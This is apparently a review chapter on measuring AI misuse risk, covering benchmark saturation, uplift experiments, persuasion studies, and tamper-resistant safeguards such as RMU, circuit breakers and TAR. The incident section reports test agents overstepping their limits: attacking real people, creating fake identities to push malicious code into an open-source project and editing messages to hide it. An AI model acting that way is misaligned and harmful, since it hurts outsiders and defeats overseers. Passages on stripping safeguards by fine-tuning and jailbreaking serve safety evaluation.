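CyBench and ExploitBench, two hacking tests, are saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes how saturation caused confusion when people compared Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on nearly saturated benchmarks. The two looked similar, but Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. In biology, a SecureBio researcher says in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that many tests are "pretty much saturated", though VCT, at 61%, still has room for higher scores.

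The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has moved to testing models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into over many steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which imitates a small company with weak defences. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run with their safeguards off. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. If models solve a range this difficult within a few months, university groups will probably struggle to build replacements fast enough.

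### Shortcuts in multiple-choice questions

Students who haven't studied can sometimes pass a multiple-choice exam by choosing the longest answer, because examiners tend to add detail to the correct one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, almost twice the rate of random guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models the four possible answers to each of 1,273 questions, but not the questions themselves. The models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. All three picked the right answer to 405 of the questions. If each had guessed independently at random, this would have happened about 20 times (1,273 × (1/4)³). The researchers removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust test.

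A model that the researchers had trained on ordinary, unfiltered data scored 53% on all the questions, 73% on the 405 that were removed and 43% on the rest. Removing those questions cuts its margin over the 25% expected from guessing from 28 points to 18, so about a third of its apparent knowledge disappears. This may overcorrect, because someone who knows biology can sometimes tell which of four statements is true without seeing the question, and the models probably answered some of the 405 from knowledge.

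Testers can also present each option separately, so that the model can't compare them. O'Brien and colleagues did this in a second version with 1,076 questions, measuring the probability the model assigned to each answer. They had to leave out questions that make no sense without the full list, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

### Leaked answers

The questions in a public benchmark can end up in the training data of later models, which may then memorize the answers. O'Brien and colleagues distinguished this problem from shortcuts. Of the three models they tested, Llama 3.3 was the best at guessing answers without the question. Its reported training data ended in December 2023, before WMDP came out in March 2024, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain that result.

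For newer models, nobody outside the developer can easily rule out leakage. Tests based on hacking competitions have the same weakness, because contestants often publish their solutions. Test designers can keep their questions private, but then other researchers can't check them. Li and colleagues made this complaint about the tests that existed before WMDP. One compromise is to publish most of the questions and hold some back. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, its training data probably included the answers.

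### Scores that are too low

A score can also understate what a model can do, which is the more dangerous error for safety. This often happens because the tester stops too early. Cooling Tower, another AISI range, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 0.1 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens and 1.4 steps with 100 million, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the model could hardly begin the attack. AISI warned in July that low-budget tests can lead policymakers to underestimate new models, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Academics are especially likely to make this mistake because few can afford many long runs.

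A model's chance of solving a task also depends on how many attempts it gets. If it has probability p of succeeding on one try, its chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 tries. Counting any success is a realistic way to score hacking, because attackers can usually see whether a break-in worked and try again. It would be misleading for laboratory advice, because a novice who receives 30 different answers may not know which one is right.

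Refusals also complicate scoring, because if a model tends to refuse the hardest questions, its score on the rest will overstate its ability. SecureBio's 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra counts only the questions the model answered. SecureBio found that on two of its other biology tests, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but did better than most other models on the rest.

Counting refusals as wrong answers can sharply lower a model's score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a run of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, in which another Claude model answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. The combined score was 93%, but it fell to 56% when refusals counted as failures. The lower figure is closer to what an ordinary user would get from Fable 5 alone, though neither figure measures what the model knows.

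### What low and high scores can show

A low score can be strong evidence of safety if the harmful task depends on the ability being tested. Suppose an attack has several steps and the attacker needs the model's help with all of them. If people using the model complete one of those steps only 2% of the time, they will complete the whole attack at most 2% of the time. NIST similarly reasons that a model that can't find a security flaw in ten lines of code is unlikely to find one in a large program.

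High scores on the individual steps of an attack prove much less than low scores do. If an attack has ten steps and the attacker has an 80% chance at each, the chance of completing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, assuming the steps are independent. The test may also have left out a step, such as buying materials without attracting attention. Li and colleagues interpret a low score on WMDP as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help, but caution that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

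A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model's best performance and the attacker can't manage the step without the model. Even then, it covers only the route to harm that they tested. A model that doesn't know something may also be able to look it up. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without the relevant biology could still answer questions about it when given the text. A low score on a test without web search therefore can't rule out much for a model that has it.

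High scores on VCT did not carry over to practice. By spring 2025 the best models were outscoring most virologists on it, but *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that models from the middle of that year often gave novices incorrect advice in a laboratory experiment. One likely reason is that a virologist wrote each VCT question and included the details that mattered, while a beginner may not know which details to mention.

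Some newer tests use tasks that are closer to real misuse. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences, and one SecureBio test measures whether an AI agent can get around the screening software. SecureBio reports that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8%. That is more worrying than a good quiz score, but an attacker who evaded screening would still have to do the laboratory work.

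### When a test causes harm

Realistic tests can be dangerous. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had been comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. In ten of the runs, AISI counted a total of 19 actions that agents took outside the simulation against real people and organisations. Two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which apparently took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

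In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. It also tried to get real people to run files it sent them. One agent left public notes offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

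A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had already gone on for three days. It admits that in several cases the outcome depended on an attentive person rather than a technical barrier.

AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, so that the test would show what a capable attacker could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

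AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, says the institute has since tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during runs and changed how it designs evaluations. AISI then resumed most of its testing.

These precautions make tests safer, but they can also make them less realistic. An agent that can't reach the internet can't download the tools a real attacker would use, so its score may be too low. University groups that test hacking agents also have to choose between safety and realism, usually without a security team to notice when something goes wrong.

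## Experiments on how much a model helps a person

Benchmarks test a model on its own, but a person who misuses a model also has to ask it useful questions, notice when an answer is wrong and carry out the advice. In an uplift study, researchers test all of this by giving some volunteers a model, letting others use only the internet, and comparing how well the two groups do.

### How an uplift study works

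As with benchmarks, researchers first choose a safe task to stand in for part of the misuse. For example, someone who wants to make a dangerous virus must keep cells alive in a dish, and volunteers can try that with a standard laboratory cell line. The researchers decide in advance what counts as success, such as the share of cells that must survive.

They then assign people to the groups at random. If volunteers could choose, the most motivated might all pick the model, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of motivation. The comparison group gets ordinary internet access because a real attacker would have it. Graders shouldn't know who had the model, because their expectations could affect the scores.

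Researchers report the result as a difference or a ratio. If 5% of people succeed with the internet and 10% with a model, the difference is five percentage points and the ratio is 2. Either figure could be partly luck, so researchers also report a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. They usually call a result statistically significant if a gap at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time when the model makes no difference.

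*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word doesn't specify how a study was designed or what it measured. A better-written plan, a faster experiment and a finished virus can all count as uplift.

### Planning an attack on paper

In 2023 RAND ran one of the first of these experiments, which Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) describe in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed models from that summer. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

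Eight experts scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four on its biology and four on its operations. The overall score was the geometric mean, the square root of the two scores multiplied together, so that a good operations score could not make up for a very poor biology score. One team scored 4.50 on operations and 1.25 on biology, which gave it an overall score of √(4.50 × 1.25) = 2.37. A simple average would have been 2.88.

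Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. Chance could easily produce a gap that size (p = 0.64), and no plan was good enough to carry out. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the effect of having a model that runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The study is fair evidence that these models didn't greatly improve planning, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

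One of the models also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. That model's result may reflect its safeguards more than its knowledge. The make-up of the teams seemed to matter more than access to a model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with different skills, and one of them, whose members were good at jailbreaking, got the highest score of any team, 5.24. The researchers attributed this to careful reading of published papers. However, fewer experts graded that team's plan, and it skipped a discussion stage that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

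OpenAI ran a similar study of GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. Walsh (2024) pointed out that the same score differences could have been significant with many more participants. This criticism applies better to OpenAI's study than to RAND's, where the teams with a model did slightly worse. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are more than three years old.

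### Novices in a laboratory

An attack requires laboratory work as well as planning. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested how much LLMs help novices with this work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Each participant worked alone in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and Sentinel Bio funded the study. They advised on the design but had no authority over it.

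All participants could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. For most of the trial, the best of these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Researchers blocked AI tools for the other 76, four of whom still reported using them occasionally.

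The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Two couriers collected and shuffled the samples so the assessors didn't know which group each came from.

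The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four people with access to models did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with model access cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

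Models seemed to help more with single steps. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that a novice with AI is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows people what to do with their hands.

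Rodriguez and colleagues went back through the participants' notebooks and conversations to test whether the result proved, as some people thought, that laboratory work depends on skills that can't be learned from text. In the DNA task, only 29 people with models tried a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 as requesting the right pieces, so 12 successes suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and used them.

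Bad advice from the models probably caused part of the failure, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better. The 41% is probably somewhat too high, since people who found the right pieces may also have been more careful in the lab. Even so, the trial is a poor guide to current models, and the best of them also score much higher on the virology test VCT.

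### Why a small trial can miss a large effect

Suppose that 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone and that a model doubles this to 10%. If 1,000 people attempted an attack, the model would produce about 50 extra successes, which would be a very serious effect. The number of participants needed in each group to detect it is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

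where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With the rates above,

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430.

The study needs about 430 people in each group, or 860 in total, to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate. With 77 in each group, the researchers would expect about four successes without the model and eight with it. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size, so they would detect the doubling only about one time in five.

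Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Seventy-five people per group is enough to detect a gap that wide, but the tasks turned out to be far harder than they or the forecasters they surveyed had expected. They calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. (This is higher than one in five partly because their test looked only for improvement.) So the trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it can't show that models made no difference.

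### A larger planning study

In July 2026 Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues published *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, one of the largest such studies so far. Amazon ran it with specialists from Nemesys Insights to test one of its own models, which it didn't name, before release, so the study isn't independent. The 527 participants planned simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Most had to have taken at least one relevant college course without finishing a degree in the subject. In three of the four scenarios, they played a lone attacker with $7,500.

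One group planned with web search on the first day and revised its plan with the model on the second. Another planned only with web search, and a third used the model from the start. This let the researchers separate the model's effect on new plans from its effect on existing ones. At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or crime graded each plan without knowing who had used the model.

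The researchers counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans benefited least. Yet experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of biological cases and 69% of chemical ones. As in the laboratory trial, people did not reliably produce better work when the model gave them good answers.

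Amazon's rule makes false alarms less likely, but it also makes a real effect easier to miss, because a model could help an attacker who starts from nothing even if it wouldn't improve a finished plan. For the radiological plans, Amazon added safeguards and reports that the model then fell below the threshold. All the scores are experts' estimates, because nobody carried out a plan.

Models help novices much more when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, and some of them used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models were of the same generation as those in Active Site's laboratory trial, so newer technology can't explain the difference in results. However, the tasks were benchmark questions, and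 a novice can do well on those by copying the model's answer.

### Comparing a model with human experts

For some kinds of misuse, the attacker doesn't need to learn anything from the model. A criminal who runs scams by text message could have the model exchange messages with victims. The relevant comparison is then between the model and the person it would replace.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

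The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the control chat, but the AI beat them by another 4.6 points (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1) and beat ordinary people by 8.2 points. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

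The advantage came largely from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it tied with the coached debaters. A scammer who wants the model to pass for a person might have to slow it down in the same way, but would still get something like a champion debater for very little money.

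The last experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading does little to reduce the risk of fraud, because a thief needs to convince the victim only once.

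These results are far more precise than those from the laboratory because a chat takes about fifteen minutes and every participant provides a score, while successes in the laboratory are rare. They are less useful for estimating marginal risk, because a criminal who writes clumsily gains more from the model than one who already employs good liars, and the study can't show which kind is more common. The participants had also agreed to be in a paid study, whereas the target of a scam can stop replying.

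### Objections and replies

Uplift studies are slow and expensive. The 153 participants in Active Site's study spent roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory, each attending about 37 four-hour sessions. A trial with 860 people would need more than five times as many hours.

Researchers can get more information from each person by recording progress instead of only final success. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends measuring success at many points along a procedure and watching how people use the model, instead of running one yes-or-no test. When Hong and colleagues split their tasks into 22 steps, people with models were ahead on 21. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who gets past one step is more likely to reach the next.

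Matching participants by skill also reduces the role of luck. *Beyond Automation* (2026) paired 40 security testers by experience, let one randomly chosen member of each pair use an AI coding assistant, and scored the weaknesses each tester reported. In a small study, pairing prevents one group from ending up with all the best people, which could easily happen with RAND's 12 teams.

Results also go out of date quickly. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and the paper came out the following February. Researchers can respond by running smaller trials more often. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to an older or a newer Claude model for the same programming task. People using the newer model, Fable 5, got as far in about 4.4 hours as people using Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task did not involve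 misuse, but the design could work for hacking or biology. It also doesn't require volunteers who will work without AI, who are increasingly hard to find.

Small trials are still noisy, even when researchers repeat them. Pooling six trials with 75 people per group gives 450 per group, which is enough for the example above, but only if the task stays the same. By the sixth trial, most of the pooled data would come from old models. A series like this is probably better for showing whether uplift is rising than for measuring its current size.

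Another reply is to use trials to calibrate benchmarks, which are cheaper to run. Researchers would run a benchmark on the models used in several trials, see how well the scores predicted uplift, and use that relationship to estimate a new model's uplift from its score. There are too few trials to do this well yet, and the large gap between computer tasks and laboratory work suggests that each kind of task would need its own calibration. It may be more practical to do this for single steps. Researchers could ask each new model the questions that novices asked in the DNA task and check whether the advice has improved, though novices would have asked different follow-up questions if they had received better answers.

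Volunteers also differ from attackers, in ways that could make an experiment understate or overstate the risk. A committed attacker could work for years, practise at home and recruit a trained biologist, while Active Site's participants had eight weeks and couldn't ask anyone for help. But the participants had a stocked laboratory and no need to hide their work. Testing people with different levels of skill would help, because a model that barely helps a beginner may be very useful to a graduate student who can spot its mistakes. Motivation is harder to imitate, and prizes are only a rough substitute.

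Results from safe tasks may not apply to dangerous ones, because a harmless virus may be easier or harder to produce than a dangerous one. Hong and colleagues also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. They tested the steps separately, so success would not have shown that a participant could complete a whole project. Researchers can choose safe tasks that need the same techniques as the dangerous procedure, but only experts who know that procedure can judge how similar the two are, and they often can't publish their reasons.

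Models are also starting to do work that these studies leave to the volunteer. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's newest model can carry out by itself. If a model can direct laboratory equipment, a novice's poor lab technique and badly worded questions will matter less, so a trial in which people do everything themselves could understate the danger.

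## Safeguards built into a model during training

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of text. In post-training, developers shape how it behaves, for example by teaching it to decline harmful requests. Outside researchers have built safeguards into both stages. So far, safeguards that keep dangerous knowledge out during pretraining have proved harder to undo than any added afterwards.

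### Why refusal training is easy to undo

Developers teach a model to refuse by showing it examples of good answers, or by having people rate its answers, and adjusting it to produce more like the preferred ones. The model can learn to refuse a request for a nerve agent recipe without losing any of its knowledge of chemistry. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, describe fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities that usually stay in place.

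The wrapper comes off easily. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, cite several studies in which a few steps of fine-tuning removed a model's refusals. (In each step, the training program adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of text.)

Safeguards built in during training matter most for open-weight models, because an attacker who runs a model on their own machine avoids the developer's filters and account monitoring. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers often can't enforce licence terms either. An open-weight model therefore needs safeguards in its weights that survive tampering. Tampering means altering the weights or the model's internal activity to remove safeguards or restore dangerous abilities.

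### Unlearning by scrambling a model's internal activity

Li and colleagues published their WMDP benchmark together with an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). As a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations, which later layers use to generate a response. RMU fine-tunes the model to make its activations useless on hazardous text while leaving them unchanged on all other text.

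The method needs a "forget set" of hazardous text and a "retain set" of harmless text. For biology, the forget set consisted of research papers on the topics in WMDP, and for hacking it consisted of passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The retain set was ordinary Wikipedia text. Training then tries to minimise a quantity called the loss, which has two parts:

L_forget = average of ‖M′(x_f) − c·u‖²

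L_retain = average of ‖M′(x_r) − M(x_r)‖²

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

Here x_f is a text from the forget set and x_r is one from the retain set. M(x) is the original model's activations on text x at one chosen layer, and M′(x) is the same layer's activations in the model that RMU is changing. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, which the researchers pick once and keep fixed. The number c sets the size of the target, and α sets the weight of the retain set. The double bars give the length of a vector, so each part of the loss is a squared distance.

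Minimising L_forget pushes the model's activations for hazardous text towards a large, meaningless vector that later layers can't use, while minimising L_retain keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values.

When developing RMU, Li and colleagues first steered a model's activations in a direction meant to represent being a novice at a subject instead of an expert. Further tests showed that the direction hardly mattered and that the benefit came from making the activations very large, so they switched to a random direction. This suggests that RMU disrupts the way a model processes hazardous text rather than giving it a novice's understanding of the subject.

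RMU had these effects on Yi-34B, one of the open-weight models that Li and colleagues tested. Guessing scores 25%.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 75.3% | 30.7% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 49.7% | 29.0% |
| General knowledge (57 subjects) | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| College biology | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| Virology | 57.2% | 22.3% |
| Computer security | 84.0% | 46.0% |

The model's scores on tests of hazardous knowledge fell almost to the level of guessing, and its general knowledge barely changed. But it also lost its knowledge of ordinary virology and much of what it knew about computer security, which defenders need too.

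RMU did well in two early tests of whether the knowledge was really gone. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's activations, which did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search that jailbroke the original model in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the altered model after 2,500. They tried this search on just one question in each subject.

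But when the team fine-tuned an unlearned model on hacking text, its WMDP score recovered. They had designed RMU for closed models, whose developers can apply it just before customers get access, and they said it doesn't reduce the risk from open models. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, sums up the problem in its title.

*Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) shows that RMU can also make a model misbehave when a harmless question contains a single word from the forget set. The paper compares these words to the hidden triggers that an attacker might plant in a model, and proposes adding random noise during training to make the model less sensitive to such words.

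### Circuit breaking

RMU targets knowledge of particular subjects. Zou, Phan and colleagues at the company Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety extended the idea to harmful answers of any kind in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). They reasoned that many jailbreaks lead to the same kind of harmful answer, so a safeguard that interrupts the model as it produces the answer doesn't need to be designed for a particular jailbreak.

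The method uses one set of harmful examples and a retain set, which includes ordinary conversations and innocent questions that sound harmful. For models that already refuse well, the researchers add examples of refusals to the retain set so that this ability survives. The losses are:

L_s = max(0, cos(R(x_s), R′(x_s)))

L_r = ‖R(x_r) − R′(x_r)‖

L = c_s·L_s + c_r·L_r

Here x_s is a harmful example and x_r is one from the retain set. R(x) and R′(x) are the activations of the original model and of the model with circuit breakers. Cosine similarity, written cos, is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine similarity of (12 − 12)/(5 × 5) = 0. Taking the maximum with 0 means that training stops driving the vectors apart once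 they are at right angles.

At step t out of T, the weights are c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T, where α is a constant. Training therefore starts with all the weight on harmful examples and ends with equal weight on both sets.

When the altered model starts to write something harmful, its activations are pushed to right angles with those that would have produced the answer, and the text usually breaks down. On harmless text, its activations stay close to the original model's. RMU pushes hazardous activations towards an arbitrary target, whereas circuit breaking only moves them away from where they were. Zou and colleagues found that the second approach gave a better balance between safety and ability.

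Researchers tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. Safeguard training cut the average attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtained harmful help, from 38.1% to 3.8%, and barely changed the model's score on a test of conversation. Some of the attacks interfered with the model's internal activity, but none fine-tuned it. The results are good evidence of protection against jailbreaks, but they don't show much about how the safeguard would hold up against an attacker who can change the weights.

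### Training against simulated attacks

Developers can also attack a model while they train it. In ordinary adversarial training, they write hostile prompts and train the model to respond to them safely. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a version that attacks the model's activations instead. At each step, the training program looks for a small change in the activations that pushes the model towards a harmful answer. It then adjusts the weights so that the model gives a harmless answer despite the change. The aim is to expose and train against abilities that ordinary prompts may not reach.

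Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) trains a safeguard to withstand fine-tuning. It starts with a safeguard much like RMU, which pushes activations for hazardous text towards random vectors. Training then simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, checks whether the safeguard still works, and adjusts the starting weights to make it last longer. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents TAR as the first method to remain robust under the paper's own red-teaming. According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers tested it against 28 simulated attackers and claimed it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

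Another method from 2024, RepNoise, pushes a model's activations for harmful questions and answers towards random noise at every layer. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

If these results had held up, developers could have released the weights of a fairly dangerous model with some confidence. Qi and colleagues cite NIST's 2024 draft as one sign that policymakers also saw durable safeguards as a way to manage open-weight models.

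### What happened when other researchers tested the claims

Qi and colleagues, from Princeton and Google, tested the released versions of RepNoise and TAR. For RepNoise, they kept the original code and settings but shuffled the order of the training examples, and ran each attack five times. In two of the three configurations they tried, the worst run left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. The original experiment had no randomness, so RepNoise's developers had seen only one possible outcome.

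TAR failed in a similar way. Before an attack, the protected model scored about 25% on WMDP's biology questions, the same as guessing. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the attacks that TAR's developers had tested. The developers had reported that two failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, each attack's best run exceeded 60%, close to the original model's score. Small changes to the settings made the attacks succeed more consistently.

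TAR's developers had also reported their results in a way that hid a weakness. Their main table gave the average over 28 attackers, which can look reassuring even though an attacker needs only one method that works. In the biology tests, 20 of the 28 used variations on one method with the same data. The developers had found that a common form of fine-tuning broke TAR, but only two of the 28 used it.

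Qi and colleagues also tested whether the models had actually lost knowledge. If a model has lost its knowledge of a subject, training it on unrelated material shouldn't bring that knowledge back. Yet RepNoise largely failed after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and TAR's score on WMDP largely recovered after training on text its developers had selected as harmless, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Even without fine-tuning, the first released version of TAR scored above 45% on the biology questions when the researchers formatted them differently and read the model's full answers.

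TAR's developers released a second version that fixed the formatting problem, but this version often answered questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. The rate at which it helped with other harmful requests also rose, from 4.3% to 18.8% on one test. Few developers would want to release a model with such serious side effects, even if the safeguard had lasted.

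In the conference version of their paper on TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) reduced their claim from resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps to resistance to hundreds. Qi and colleagues accept that such methods may still make attacks harder in some cases. They mainly objected to claims that went beyond what the tests showed.

They recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard should withstand, and compare this to the certification of safes, where one rating means that an expert with common burglary tools failed to open the safe in 15 minutes. Testers should then design attacks for the particular safeguard, repeat them with different random choices, emphasise the worst result and check for side effects on a wide range of tasks.

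### A shared test of tamper resistance

Before 2026, researchers couldn't easily compare these safeguards because each team tested its own with different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common set of tests that anyone can run. It cites a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report that their safeguards resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while tests by other researchers found that the best methods resist several hundred.

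Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. For each combination of model and attack, an automated search ran 40 trials to find the most damaging settings, so a safeguard was less likely to pass just because the testers chose weak settings. The researchers scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

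An attack counted only if the model's score on a test of general ability fell by no more than a tenth. Without this rule, an attack could appear to succeed by producing a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to help. The rule may exclude attacks that would still be useful to someone willing to accept a weaker model, but it makes a high score more meaningful.

All 21 models failed, with the most harmful attack on each producing a harmfulness score above 0.74. Many had scored far lower before the attack. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with special protections, including circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and TAR. Hossain and colleagues used weights released by the inventors of these methods, so faulty reimplementations can't explain the result. The protections may still make an attacker search longer for an attack that works.

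TamperBench mainly measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, not whether it knows enough to answer them accurately. It also can't cover every attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that tests of tamper resistance have focused too much on harmful fine-tuning, because people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources than fine-tuning takes. A safeguard that resisted fine-tuning perfectly could still fail against these other attacks.

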